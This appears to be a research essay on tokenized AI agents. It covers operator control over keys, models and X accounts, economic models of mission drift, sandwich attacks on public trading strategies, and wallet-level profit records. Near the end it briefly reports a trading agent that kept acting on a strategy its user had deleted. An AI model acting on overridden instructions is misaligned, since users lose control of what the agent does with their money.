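Virtuals has more influence over a GAME agent than over one that runs ElizaOS on the operator's own machine. Developers need an access key from Virtuals to use GAME, and a company that issues keys can normally withdraw them. Project 37's *G.A.M.E Framework*, a third-party description, says developers can also switch on a ready-made X agent through the Virtuals platform, which would make them more dependent on it. CoinDesk notes that developers can use GAME for agents with or without a token, so owning the token does not by itself give anyone access to the agent's goal.

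### Keys, models and servers

According to elizaOS, an ElizaOS operator can give the Solana plugin either the wallet's secret key or only its public address, which lets the agent see the balance but not spend it. In one version of the software, the secret keys are stored in the running program's settings and in a configuration file, so the operator, or anyone else with full control of that computer, could use the key without involving the agent. This is one reason a public record of a wallet's trades does not prove that an AI made them.

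Yu and colleagues describe a different arrangement for agents' wallets on Virtuals. The platform creates an NFT, a token with only one copy, for each agent and ties a blockchain account to it. Under the standard that Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT controls the account and can spend the agent's money. Buying the agent's ordinary tokens does not give the buyer that control.

The operator also chooses the language model. An older version of elizaOS, described in *Character Files*, required the character file to name a model provider. Newer versions can load a different provider's plugin depending on which access keys the operator has supplied. Changing the model can alter an agent's behavior even if its instructions stay the same, and token holders might notice only from its posts. The provider also has some control, since it can retire a model, raise its price or refuse certain requests.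 Operators can reduce their dependence on providers by running a model on their own computers, which elizaOS supports.

Whoever administers the server has the broadest powers. elizaOS lists commands to update, stop or permanently delete an agent, to edit or erase its memories, and to delete its logs. The power to delete logs also matters for research, because an operator accused of promoting a token would have a reason to use it. If the operator rents the server, the hosting company can usually shut the server down too, though it has little reason to care about the agent's purpose.

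### X and the Eliza accounts

In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS, and its founder, Shaw Walters. Eliza Labs and Walters sued X Corp. on August 27 in federal court in San Francisco, alleging fraud, antitrust violations and unlawful removal from the platform (Agraz, 2025, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*).

CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports that X allegedly demanded $600,000 a year for an enterprise license after meetings in February, when Eliza Labs was already paying more than $20,000 a year in fees. According to MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025), the complaint says X meant the suspensions to force Eliza Labs to buy the license.

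Eliza Labs also accused X of asking for technical details and then launching copycat products, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*. One alleged example was Ani, an AI companion that Musk's xAI released in July. The Defiant reports that Eliza Labs said it complied with a cease-and-desist order from X, but that X still refused to restore the accounts.

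These are one side's allegations, and X may have had a legitimate reason for the suspensions. Either way, X could remove the accounts, and the operator had to negotiate or sue to get them back. Token holders could not have restored them, even by a unanimous vote.

The suspended accounts belonged to a company and its founder, but agents depend on X in the same way. An ElizaOS agent that uses X's official interface can post only after its operator has applied for a developer account, been approved and obtained credentials. A suspension would stop an agent that only posts on X, but one that trades could keep trading.

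X's rules can also discourage promotion. A Mintlify-hosted guide to the ElizaOS plugin advises operators to space out posts and vary their content to avoid suspension. An agent that repeated its token's name all day might please holders for a while, but it would risk losing the account it needs to reach them.

### What a token vote can reach

| Lever | Who controls it directly | Who else can limit or influence it | What a token vote can do by code |
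|---|---|---|---|
| Character file or GAME goal | Operator | Virtuals can refuse access to GAME; holders and outsiders can affect behavior through messages, but cannot edit the text | Nothing |
| Choice of model | Operator | Model provider can change or withdraw the model | On Virtuals, record an approved model, which somebody must then load |
| Plugins | Operator | Outsiders write many of them | Nothing |
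| Wallet keys | Operator, or whoever controls the server; for a Virtuals NFT account, the NFT's owner | Thieves, if they obtain a key | Control spending only if the money is in a contract that obeys votes |
| Social media account | Operator, who has the credentials | Social network can suspend it or restrict posting | Nothing |
| Hosting | Operator or a hosting company | Platform, if it runs the agent | Nothing |
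| Token contract | The contract's code, and any account to which it gives special powers | Platform, which writes the launch rules | Change whatever the code puts under the control of votes |

The table describes the usual arrangement. A vote takes effect automatically only where a smart contract controls what is being voted on, which in practice means tokens, money and entries on the blockchain. Any other change needs the operator's consent, including changes to the instructions that come closest to being an agent's goals.

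Money is the easiest of the remaining controls to put under a binding vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes accounts run by smart contracts instead of a single key, whose rules can cap spending or make a permission expire. A project could put its treasury in such an account, give the agent a small weekly allowance and require a vote for anything larger. Creating a simple account of this kind on Ethereum uses about 18 times as much computation as an ordinary transfer, which is a minor expense for a treasury worth millions. However, the technical standards are not fully settled, and only 2 of the 13 that deal directly with AI agents had reached final status.

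Binding the character file to a vote is harder. ElizaOS can run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can provide evidence of which program is running. An operator could in principle set one up to load a new character file only after a vote approved it. But the operator would have to choose that design, and holders would need a way to check that the posts came from the protected program. The X account would remain a weak point, because anyone who still had its password could post by hand, and X could still suspend it.

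A binding vote on treasury spending may still give token holders some influence over an agent's instructions. An operator who needs the treasury to pay for servers has a reason to make the changes holders ask for, even if no code requires it. The operator has much less reason to do so if trading fees cover the bills.

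## Why a tradable token could change an agent's goals, in theory

Because the operator usually controls an agent's instructions, a token matters mainly if it gives the operator a reason to change them, or to spend the week on promotion and leave them alone. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A token's price responds to attention sooner than to finished work. A popular post can bring in buyers within minutes, while a better trading strategy takes weeks to build and longer to judge. Yu and colleagues describe prices in this market as driven by attention, with patterns that vanish when the attention fades.
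2. Operators earn from price and trading volume, as founders on Virtuals do.
3. Token holders can reward or punish an operator at once, by buying, selling or complaining on the day of a post.
4. The stated mission is hard to measure. Nobody has an agreed unit for entertaining fans, and a few months of profit in a rising market say little about an investor's skill.

An operator in this position gets fast feedback on promotion, in the form of money, and slow, vague feedback on everything else. They could drift from the mission without ever deciding to abandon it, even if the language model has no motive of its own.

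### Dividing effort between the mission and promotion

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker whose employer can measure only some of the worker's tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

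In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of performance, x. The employer pays a wage of

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. A higher α encourages more work on the measured task, but it can also draw effort away from the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. Suppose the job is worthless without some care, and an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. The best bonus for finishing on time is then zero, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed, since care earns them nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point,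 so on a fixed wage the contractor still does a fair amount of work and divides it as the owner asks.

A simpler example with diminishing returns gives a less extreme result. An operator has one unit of effort and puts m into the mission and p into promotion, so m + p = 1. The operator chooses the split that maximizes

s√m + t√p

Here s is how strongly mission work rewards the operator, through service income, reputation or personal satisfaction. The reward for promotion is t, which includes trading fees and gains on the operator's own tokens. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task brings in less than the one before. At the best split, a little more effort would gain the same on either task:

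s ÷ (2√m) = t ÷ (2√p)

This gives p ÷ m = t² ÷ s², so the share of effort that goes to promotion is

p = t² ÷ (s² + t²)

| Reward for promotion compared with the mission (t ÷ s) | Effort on promotion | Mission output, compared with full effort | Total effort needed to restore the lost mission work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | 95% | 1.1 times |
| Equal | 50% | 71% | 2 times |
| Double | 80% | 45% | 5 times |
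| Triple | 90% | 32% | 10 times |

The split is sensitive to the rewards because the formula squares them. If the rewards for mission work and promotion start out equal and the reward for promotion then triples, as it might in a boom, the operator cuts mission work from half of their effort to a tenth.

The last column concerns the operator's total effort, which the basic example holds fixed even though a token can pay for more staff. If a token sale let a project do ten times as much work, the project could spend 90% of its effort on promotion and still do as much for its mission as before. A critic could fairly call that drift, but the agent's users would be no worse off.

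The example also treats the two tasks as rivals, although a good song both entertains fans and attracts buyers. Attention is a reasonable measure of success for an entertainer, so the conflict should be milder than for an agent that does research or invests money. The example also leaves out time, so it can't represent an operator who gives up income now to earn more later. It shows the direction of the incentive, but it can't establish the values of s and t or that real operators respond this way.

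Besides a smaller bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the competing task or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An agent project could do both by banning the agent from mentioning its token and hiring someone else to handle marketing. But the market sets t, not an employer, and the person who would have to impose these limits is often the operator who earns from promotion.

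### Tokens as a promise not to exploit users

A token can also protect the people a project serves. Sockin and Xiong (2022), in *Decentralization Through Tokenization*, model a platform on which users trade with each other. If shareholders own it, they subsidize new users at first, because a larger platform earns more in fees. Later they exploit those users, for instance by selling their data, if that would bring in more than the remaining fees. Users foresee this, so fewer join, and the owners would be better off if they could make a binding promise not to exploit users.

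Utility tokens, which give access to a service but no share of its income, can provide that promise. Each user buys a token to join, which gives them voting rights, and users won't vote to sell their own data. But this leaves no owner with a reason to subsidize newcomers. Sockin and Xiong conclude that utility tokens suit platforms with weak demand, where the temptation to exploit users is greatest, and shares suit those with strong demand.

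The protection depends on who owns the tokens. Sockin and Xiong also study tokens that pay out the platform's fees to their holders. These tokens produce the best possible outcome if only users can buy them, because heavy users' fees support light users. But the payments also attract investors who never use the platform. When demand is weak enough, a large investor buys a majority and votes to exploit the users. The fear of exploitation lowers the token's price, which makes a majority cheaper to buy.

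Agent tokens rarely pay out income, but Sockin and Xiong note that buyers optimistic about the price can cause the same problem. The software can't distinguish these buyers from users, and someone's holding may not reflect how much they use the service. UT Austin's *Study shows why decentralized platforms backslide* (2023) quotes Sockin as saying that power on such platforms often ends up with a few individuals or institutions.

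Most agent tokens meet neither condition for the promise to work. Their votes seldom control the agent's instructions, and fans can follow or talk to an agent without owning its token. Turning a singer into a promoter would be a small version of the exploitation in the model, since it might benefit token holders at the expense of fans who have no vote. Sockin and Xiong suggest giving a platform's users more voting weight, perhaps based on the fees they pay, because faking use costs more than buying tokens. An agent that sells services could do this by giving votes to its paying customers.

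Abadi and Brunnermeier (2024), in *Token-Based Platform Governance*, are more optimistic. A platform that mistreats its users lowers the value of the tokens it sells, so its owners have a reason to treat users well. If the tokens only give access to services, this incentive works when the platform can commit not to dilute them by issuing more. A fixed supply in one contract doesn't guarantee that, because a team can move to a new token, as Pilot3 did. Abadi and Brunnermeier find that tokens combining services with a share of profits help even without such a commitment. Sockin and Xiong's warning about profit-sharing tokens applies when outside investors can take control, so the effect of sharing profits may depend on who buys the tokens.

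### What openness costs an investment agent

The makers of an investment agent could publish its strategy so that anyone could check whether it keeps to its mission. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can be expensive. It studies collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, which make trading decisions for a group of people, and counts ai16z among them. The "bind" is that publishing the strategy exposes investors to outside traders, while keeping it private exposes them to insiders.

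If a strategy is private, someone who knows the next trade can buy first and profit at the investors' expense. Fábrega and colleagues prove that an insider can have this advantage only if the strategy is at least partly private. Privacy doesn't always create the advantage, because some secrets are useless to a trader.

If an agent's strategy is public, anyone can run the algorithm and see what the agent is about to buy. Suppose a liquidity pool contains 10,000 tokens and $100,000, and follows the constant-product rule that Virtuals' curve appears to use. An agent plans to buy 500 tokens, which would cost $5,263 before fees. A trader who knows this buys 100 tokens first, for $1,010. The agent then pays $5,373 for its 500 tokens, which raises the price further, and the trader sells the 100 tokens back for $1,120. The trader makes $110 from this "sandwich" attack, and the agent overpays by the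 same amount.

The agent can defend itself by refusing to pay more than a set limit. Fábrega and colleagues prove that in a single encounter, a limit just above the current price eliminates the cost of openness. If the encounters repeat, however, an attacker can push the price past the limit so that the agent's purchase fails, and threaten to do this every time unless the agent raises its limit and leaves some profit to take. Carrying out the threat costs the attacker money, so the attacker has to make it believable, perhaps by committing to it in a smart contract. For a simplified version of these repeated encounters, Fábrega and colleagues prove that the threat can force the agent to give up part of its profit in every round.

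That proof treats all attackers as a single attacker. Rival traders might struggle to keep up the threat, because each would prefer another to pay for blocking the agent's purchases. But simulations by Fábrega and colleagues suggest the losses don't depend on this threat. They gave an algorithm perfect knowledge of future prices and ran it on market data from June 2024 to July 2025. An attacker reduced the algorithm's profit under all 3,072 combinations of settings. In one run, sandwich attacks on a public strategy cut profits by 27.6%. In another, a private strategy lost 17.8% when it leaked only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, about two minutes ahead. No real agent can foresee prices, so these figures are not estimates of what ai16z lost. The attacker also ignored trades too small to move the price enough to cover the fees.

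Ordinary investment funds face the same choice, but the law lets them keep their strategies private and discourages insiders from exploiting those strategies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that less regulated markets have to rely on technical safeguards instead. For example, Fábrega and colleagues propose using a public program to randomly vary a private strategy's trades, and rewarding anyone who proves they can predict those trades.

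The bind makes drift harder to detect, because the secrecy that protects a fund's profits can also hide a decision to buy tokens that the operator owns. But it doesn't justify every kind of secrecy. A fund could publish its trades and the reasons for them afterward, which would barely reduce its profits unless the old trades helped others predict new ones. A singer agent could publish its system prompt, because the prompt doesn't reveal any upcoming trades for others to sandwich. The theorems also don't explain every conflict in this market. Yu and colleagues connect the bind to platforms that earn fees on trading volume regardless of how their users fare, but that conflict would exist even if nobody could predict an agent's trades.

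### The case for market discipline

The argument for drift assumes that a token's price reflects promotion rather than work on the mission. Holmstrom and Tirole (1993), in *Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring*, give a reason to doubt this by showing that a company's share price can contain information about performance that nobody could extract from its profit figures. Tel Aviv University lecture notes under the same title explain that once shares trade publicly, speculators investigate the company because they can profit from what they learn, and their trades move the price. The owners can then link a manager's pay to that price. Somebody who tests an AI agent, finds it useless and sells its token also adds information to the price. When a mission is hard to measure, a price set by thousands of traders might be the best measure available, and a token would then strengthen the reward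 for mission work.

This argument depends on a liquid market. Holmstrom and Tirole find that prices contain less information when liquidity is lower, and that concentrated ownership reduces liquidity. Many agent tokens barely trade, and founders may own a large part of the supply. Anonymity is a smaller problem because anonymous traders can still be well informed. However, anonymous insiders can also profit at other holders' expense with little risk of punishment.

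Weak legal claims are a bigger problem for the argument. A trader who learns that a company's profits will rise has a reason to buy its shares, because shareholders have a claim on those profits. If a token carries no claim on an agent's income and nobody needs it to use the service, a trader who learns that the agent is excellent has a reason to buy only if other buyers will care. The price would then combine people's forecasts of attention, perhaps very accurately.

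*Liquidity, Information Aggregation, and Market-Based Pay in an Efficient Market*, a discussion paper on executive pay, finds that even in a well-functioning stock market, a share price doesn't fully reflect the damage from a chief executive's lack of effort. It proposes tying more of the executive's pay to the share price. Doing the same for an agent would make the problem worse if its token price mostly reflects attention.

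Another argument is that long-term holders want a product that works, because hype fades and a useful service keeps attracting demand. This is plausible for people who expect to keep their tokens. But if a new product takes six months to finish, a holder with a 10% chance of selling in any given week has only about a 6% chance of still owning the token by then. If the weekly chance of selling is 1%, the chance of still owning it is about 77%. We can't tell from theory which selling rate is closer to the truth for agent tokens, though the quick selling after Virtuals' Genesis launches suggests short holding periods there.

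Patient holders may also prefer promotion if they expect to sell to someone more optimistic. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Executive Compensation and Short-termist Behavior in Speculative Markets*, show that when a share price includes a speculative premium, shareholders may do best by rewarding managers for raising that premium at the expense of the company's long-run value. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, report supporting evidence from real companies. The theory applies when investors disagree and pessimists can't easily bet against the price. Small agent tokens seem to fit, because a pessimist would first have to find someone willing to lend the tokens. If the theory holds here, better voting rights for holders would not prevent the agent's goals from drifting, because holders might vote for the change.

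Locking tokens can lengthen the operator's horizon, because a founder who can't sell for a year has to care what the token will be worth by then. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on ownership supports this idea. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Because franchisees also gain if their outlet becomes more valuable, the chain can reward them strongly for current sales without much fear that they will run the outlet down.

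A locked token works like the outlet only if its price on the unlock date reflects what the founder has built. If the price reflects attention instead, the lock may only delay the founder's promotion of the token. Under Unicorn, a high enough valuation also ends the lock early, so successful promotion can let the founder sell sooner. An anonymous founder may also own other tokens in wallets that nobody has linked to them, and sell those first. In Sockin and Xiong's model, the developer keeps no tokens, because a large stake would bring the power to exploit users. A founder's stake can therefore motivate them to improve the agent, but it can also let them overrule its users.

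The broadest defense is that strangers already govern companies through markets. Many shareholders sell quickly and know little about the business, yet listed companies still make medicines and aircraft, which suggests that speculation alone need not ruin an organization. But shareholders normally elect directors who have legal duties, and they can rely on disclosure rules and sue over fraud. Yu and colleagues say investment agents have pseudonymous operators and no regulatory oversight, and they find no reliable way for a treasury's gains to reach token holders.

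Projects could create some of these links. Yu and colleagues suggest letting holders exchange tokens for a share of the treasury, or paying managers only for gains above the fund's previous peak. If 100 million tokens were redeemable for equal shares of a $10 million treasury, each could be exchanged for 10 cents. Traders could buy any token that fell to 6 cents and redeem it, which would push the price back up. Redemption would tie the price to the fund's results by keeping it from staying far below each token's share of the treasury, but it wouldn't help with a singer whose main asset is an audience.

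Market discipline is therefore most likely to work when the token is liquid, the operator is known and holders have an enforceable claim on what the agent earns. Few agent tokens meet all three conditions, so the argument for drift rests on more realistic assumptions about this market. Estimating the size of the effect requires evidence from the records.

### Predictions that records could test

| Record | If the token causes drift | If the market disciplines operators |
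|---|---|---|
| Posts, edits and releases after a token falls further than other agent tokens | More talk of the token, exchange listings or buybacks, especially if the operator still owns tokens | More repairs and improvements to the service |
| Token price and later use of the service | Price follows bursts of attention and does not predict use | Price rises before use grows and falls before it shrinks |
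| Votes on how to spend a treasury | Holders prefer buybacks to product work, even when the product lacks money | Holders pay for product work that they expect to raise the token's long-run value |
| The months around a team's unlock date | Promotion peaks before the team can sell, and work slows afterward | Work continues at a similar pace after the team can sell |
| Similar agents with and without tokens | Those with tokens spend a larger share of their effort on promotion | Those with tokens spend no larger a share on promotion and improve faster |

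The first comparison uses a token's fall relative to other tokens, which excludes sector-wide crashes. A third possible result is that operators neither promote the token nor improve the service after a fall, in which case the price may not influence them at all.

Comparing prices with later use is the cleanest of these tests because it doesn't require guessing an operator's motives. A researcher could check whether a rise in the price of an agent's token on Virtuals predicts more completed jobs six months later, excluding subsidized jobs and those ordered by other agents. A strong link would undermine the claim that prices mostly follow attention, even if some operators still spent their time promoting tokens.

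## What trading records show about treasuries and token holders

A blockchain records every transfer, so an outsider can work out how much an agent's treasury and its token holders each earned. Yu and colleagues calculated both for investment agents, whose success at their stated mission is easier to measure than a singing agent's. If the market rewarded an agent for pursuing that mission, its holders should generally have done well when its treasury did.

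Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Their industry would benefit from a favorable account of agent tokens, which makes their unflattering results more believable. Their interpretation deserves more suspicion, because they treat the poor results as signs of an immature market rather than of a flaw in the model of selling tokens for agents.

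### Few agents traded on their own

For the study, Yu and colleagues collected about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects from CoinGecko and from Messari, a database that covers venture funding. They kept the 1,035 that used blockchain-based financial services, existed mainly to invest or advise on investing, and presented themselves as using AI. They then examined 10 of these closely, favoring the largest of each type, and they don't claim that the 10 are representative.

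Of the 10, only three actively traded pooled funds: Axelrod, ai16z's agent Eliza, and Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade real money. Two others moved deposits between services that pay a yield, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades. The count of three may be too high, because Yu and colleagues list Alpha Arena's money as belonging to its organizers.

Four of the 10 had public wallets, but Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether software or a person had initiated the trades in any of them.

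They also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals. The ElizaOS team said the original plan was to combine social media sentiment, blockchain data and private information to find small memecoins before other traders did, and that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Virtuals had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, but its team said that few of them could execute trades in any advanced way and that the successful ones had founders with trading expertise. Two interviews are not much evidence, and the Virtuals team has some reason to blame weak results on founders. But both teams were playing down their own products, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

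If a person picks the trades, then asking whether a token changed the agent's goals mostly means asking whether it changed that person's.

### Calculating a wallet's profit

The profit analysis covers 11 treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that held the matching tokens. Seven of the projects used ElizaOS, and the others were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. Including Truth Terminal is odd because the survey of 10 projects found no blockchain address for it.

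Yu and colleagues compared each wallet's balance from one day to the next. They counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale. To work out the profit on a sale, they assumed that holders sell their oldest tokens first, a rule called first in, first out.

Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and later another 100 at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. The first 100 tokens sold cost $1 each, for a profit of $50. The other 50 cost $2 each, for a loss of $25, so the realized profit is $25. The wallet still has 50 tokens, which cost $100 in total. If the price then falls to 10 cents, they are worth $5, an unrealized loss of $95. Overall, the wallet has lost $70.

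The wallet paid $300, received $225 and has $5 left, so the total is the same under any rule for matching sales with purchases. The first-in, first-out rule affects only how much of that total counts as realized, so it can't explain the study's main findings.

The treatment of transfers matters more because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, their data can't distinguish a purchase from a gift, a newly created token or a move between wallets. If a project gives someone tokens when the price is $2 and the price later falls to 10 cents, the method records a loss of $1.90 per token for a person who paid nothing. It also misses anyone who buys and sells within one day, as bots that buy tokens the moment they launch often do.

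### Who gained and who lost

At the end of February 2026, the 11 treasuries had a combined gain of $34.3 million, and the wallets had a combined loss of $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highs. SOL fell 54% from its high to its low during the main study period, October 2024 to November 2025. Yu and colleagues call the tokens' fall nearly twice as severe, but this understates the difference, because $100 put into SOL at its high would have been worth $46 at its low, compared with $7 for the average agent token.

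The combined loss was spread very unevenly across the projects. Yu and colleagues report the totals for Truth Terminal and Zerebro. The other totals in this table are each project's average result multiplied by its number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Median wallet | Wallets with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | –$4.5 million | –$3.93 | 66.6% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | –$0.01 | 53.8% |
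| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | –$0.19 | 65.8% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | –$165.8 million | –$29.69 | 78.1% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | –$53.9 million | –$21.05 to $0 | 37.2% to 83.7% |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but accounted for 86% of the net loss. Holders of the three most popular tokens, who had 90% of the wallets, were together about $28 million ahead. A single Aiccelerate wallet lost $56.7 million, a fifth of what all the project's tokens were worth at their peak. To lose that much, an ordinary buyer would have needed to buy an enormous share of the supply near the top. The wallet may have belonged to the team, an exchange or a liquidity pool, and Yu and colleagues describe no step that removes such wallets, so the $191.7 million figure is uncertain.

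There is stronger evidence that a few wallets took most of the gains. Across all the projects, 62.2% of wallets lost money, 28% made money and the rest broke exactly even. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in total, took 81.4% of all gains. They made $1.81 billion, or about $700,000 each. These figures imply total gains of about $2.22 billion and total losses of about $2.41 billion, so trading the tokens mostly moved money from one group of holders to another. Yu and colleagues compare the payoffs to those of Ponzi and pyramid schemes, but stress that they aren't accusing the platforms of running one. One person can own many wallets and one exchange wallet can serve many customers, so gains could be more or less concentrated among people than among wallets.

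Most wallets lost very little. Yu and colleagues write that the median return was negative on every platform, but their own table gives a median of zero for Lola and kotopia. Fewer than half the wallets on either platform lost money, so those zeros can't be small losses rounded up. They also give two figures for the peak of holders' combined gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The smaller figure may describe only ai16z's holders, who were up $2.45 billion at one point.

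The treasuries' gain is questionable too. Yu and colleagues say the treasuries "retain" over $30 million in paper gains, and count ai16z's among the profitable ones. But the assets they list for ai16z peaked at $23.0 million and were worth $138,957 on November 30, 2025. If both figures describe the same wallet, nearly all of its profit must have come from tokens already transferred out. The method counts every transfer out as a sale, so a team that moved tokens to another of its own wallets would appear to have made a profit.

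### How loosely prices followed treasuries

Yu and colleagues concluded from cases like Aiccelerate and Truth Terminal that a treasury's gains don't reliably reach token holders. Aiccelerate's treasury gained while its holders lost heavily. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money, though its holders as a group made some.

They also take 10 agents, three of them on Virtuals, and compare each token's peak market capitalization with the peak value of the assets the agent managed.

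| Agent | Peak market capitalization | Peak managed assets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,110 |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,190 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275.0 million | $171,956 | 1,600 |
| ai16z | $2.72 billion | $23.0 million | 118 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.4 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 1.0 |

Yu and colleagues write that Axelrod and Vader AI both had ratios above 10,000, but their figures put Vader AI's at about half that. Vader AI's ratio may have been higher on the day its token peaked, because most treasuries peaked later than their tokens, but Yu and colleagues don't report a figure for that day.

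Eight of the 10 agents had a ratio of market value to assets held above 10. The paper compares them with established blockchain protocols such as Aave and Uniswap, whose ratios are below 1. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the assets in those protocols belong to users who can withdraw them. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency are a better match, and they trade at between one and three times the value of what they hold.

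A high ratio doesn't prove that traders ignored the treasury, because a young company can be worth many times its assets if investors expect it to grow. ai16z's token was also a bet on a popular software framework. Measuring how much prices responded to investment results would require comparing changes in each treasury's value with later changes in its token's price, after removing market-wide movements. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test.

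### What the gap rewards

Suppose ai16z's agent had earned 10% on its treasury at the peak, or about $2.3 million. If the token's total value had risen by that full amount, its price would have gone up by less than 0.1%. A popular post that raised the price by 1% would have added $27 million to the total value on paper. An operator holding 5% of the tokens would have gained about $115,000 from the investment return and nearly $1.4 million from the post.

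If the popular post were about a good trade, the operator would still profit mainly from publicizing the trade, and a lucky trade would work as well as a skillful one. Treasury gains are also much larger relative to the token's value in small projects. At kotopia, a 10% gain on the treasury would have equaled nearly 10% of the token's peak value, so holders had reason to care about investment results if they had some claim on them.

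For most of these agents, then, anyone who owned the token stood to gain more from attention than from good investing. But people don't always follow their incentives, and wallet records contain no prompts, posts or working hours, so the records can't show whether an operator shifted effort from investing to promotion.

Some patterns that look like drift also have innocent explanations. Every agent in the comparison had at least one token worth under $10 million among its largest holdings, and most of the portfolios consisted largely of such tokens. The ElizaOS team says it was aiming at small memecoins from the start, so ai16z's portfolio fits the original plan rather than showing a serious fund's drift into speculation. At least three treasuries, including ai16z's, also had their own project's token among their three largest holdings. They may have bought it to support its price, but the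 tokens could equally have been left over from the launch.

### Agents on Base

The profit analysis leaves out agents on Virtuals, which run on the Base blockchain. Yu and colleagues explain that people had to get VIRTUAL before buying any agent's token, so a VIRTUAL balance can't be assigned to one agent. Someone could still track the agent tokens themselves. Because of this exclusion, the study never measured holders' profits for Axelrod and Vader AI, the agents with the two most extreme ratios.

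The most detailed record from Base comes from agents that had no token of their own. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems they built. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, users put real money into 3,505 vaults, and a language model traded 12 memecoins for each user over 21 days in February and March 2026. Users set five sliders, which controlled settings such as risk and trade size, and could add written instructions. They owned the contents of their vaults, so they bore the gains and losses directly.

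The median vault still lost 51% of its value, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. The test was harsh because each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest memecoin. But these agents lost heavily without having a token to promote, so heavy losses are weak evidence that a token has distracted an agent from investing.

On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same memecoin within an hour. All of them ran the same model and traded from the same short list, and their portfolios grew more alike over the three weeks. Some of the crowding in agents' own portfolios could likewise come from common software. The vaults' trades also weaken Yu and colleagues' inference that shared stories drove the market, which they drew from agent tokens peaking at about the same time.

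The second system, which ran from June 2026, traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched sample of human traders. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models, they found no measurable difference in decision quality. This supports what the ElizaOS team said about language models and trading, at least over short periods and with the models of mid-2026.

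Barton and colleagues could study control directly because, unlike Yu and colleagues, they had logs connecting each trade to the model's input and output. In the first system, the sliders limited what a user's written instructions could do, while in the second, the instructions often overrode the slider for trading frequency. The builders' design therefore determined whether a user's slider settings or written instructions took precedence. The builders also influenced trades without changing any instructions. Agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets and picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

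One agent based 31 of its 32 positions on a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited the strategy three weeks later. An edit to an agent's written goal may therefore take effect late, or only in part, if the old goal remains in its memory. In studies of mission drift, a dated edit is good evidence of what the operator wanted but weaker evidence of what the agent then did.

Records of tokenized agents on Base are much more limited. Dune, a blockchain data company, counted about 72,000 traders of agent-related tokens there over 30 days in early 2026, with roughly $260 million of activity, or about $3,600 per trader. These figures show interest in the tokens but don't measure profit. Okoth (2025) reports that one large investor put $23 million into six agent tokens on Base, including aixbt's, and sold them for $2.58 million. This 89% loss is close to the average fall on Solana, but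 the case made the news because it was extreme.

Counts of agents are also an unreliable guide to real activity. Dune reported about 21,000 agents on Base in a registry that follows ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents an identity on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) sorted registrations under the same standard on several blockchains and found that 49.5% were empty and 47% were templates that people rarely revisited after registration. Only 0.9% were what the study calls "genuine", meaning that the agent lists richer functions and shows little sign of mass production. Nearly all of those were on Base, and they may still depend on human help.

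### Prices, use and work on the product

An agent that doesn't invest has no treasury return to compare with its token, so the nearest equivalent is how much people use it. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviewed 10 larger projects that sell computing power, data or AI services for tokens. At SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, many listed services had no traffic. At Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, many datasets were tests or had no users. Render, which rents out graphics processors, was an exception, with usage up 121% in one quarter of 2023.

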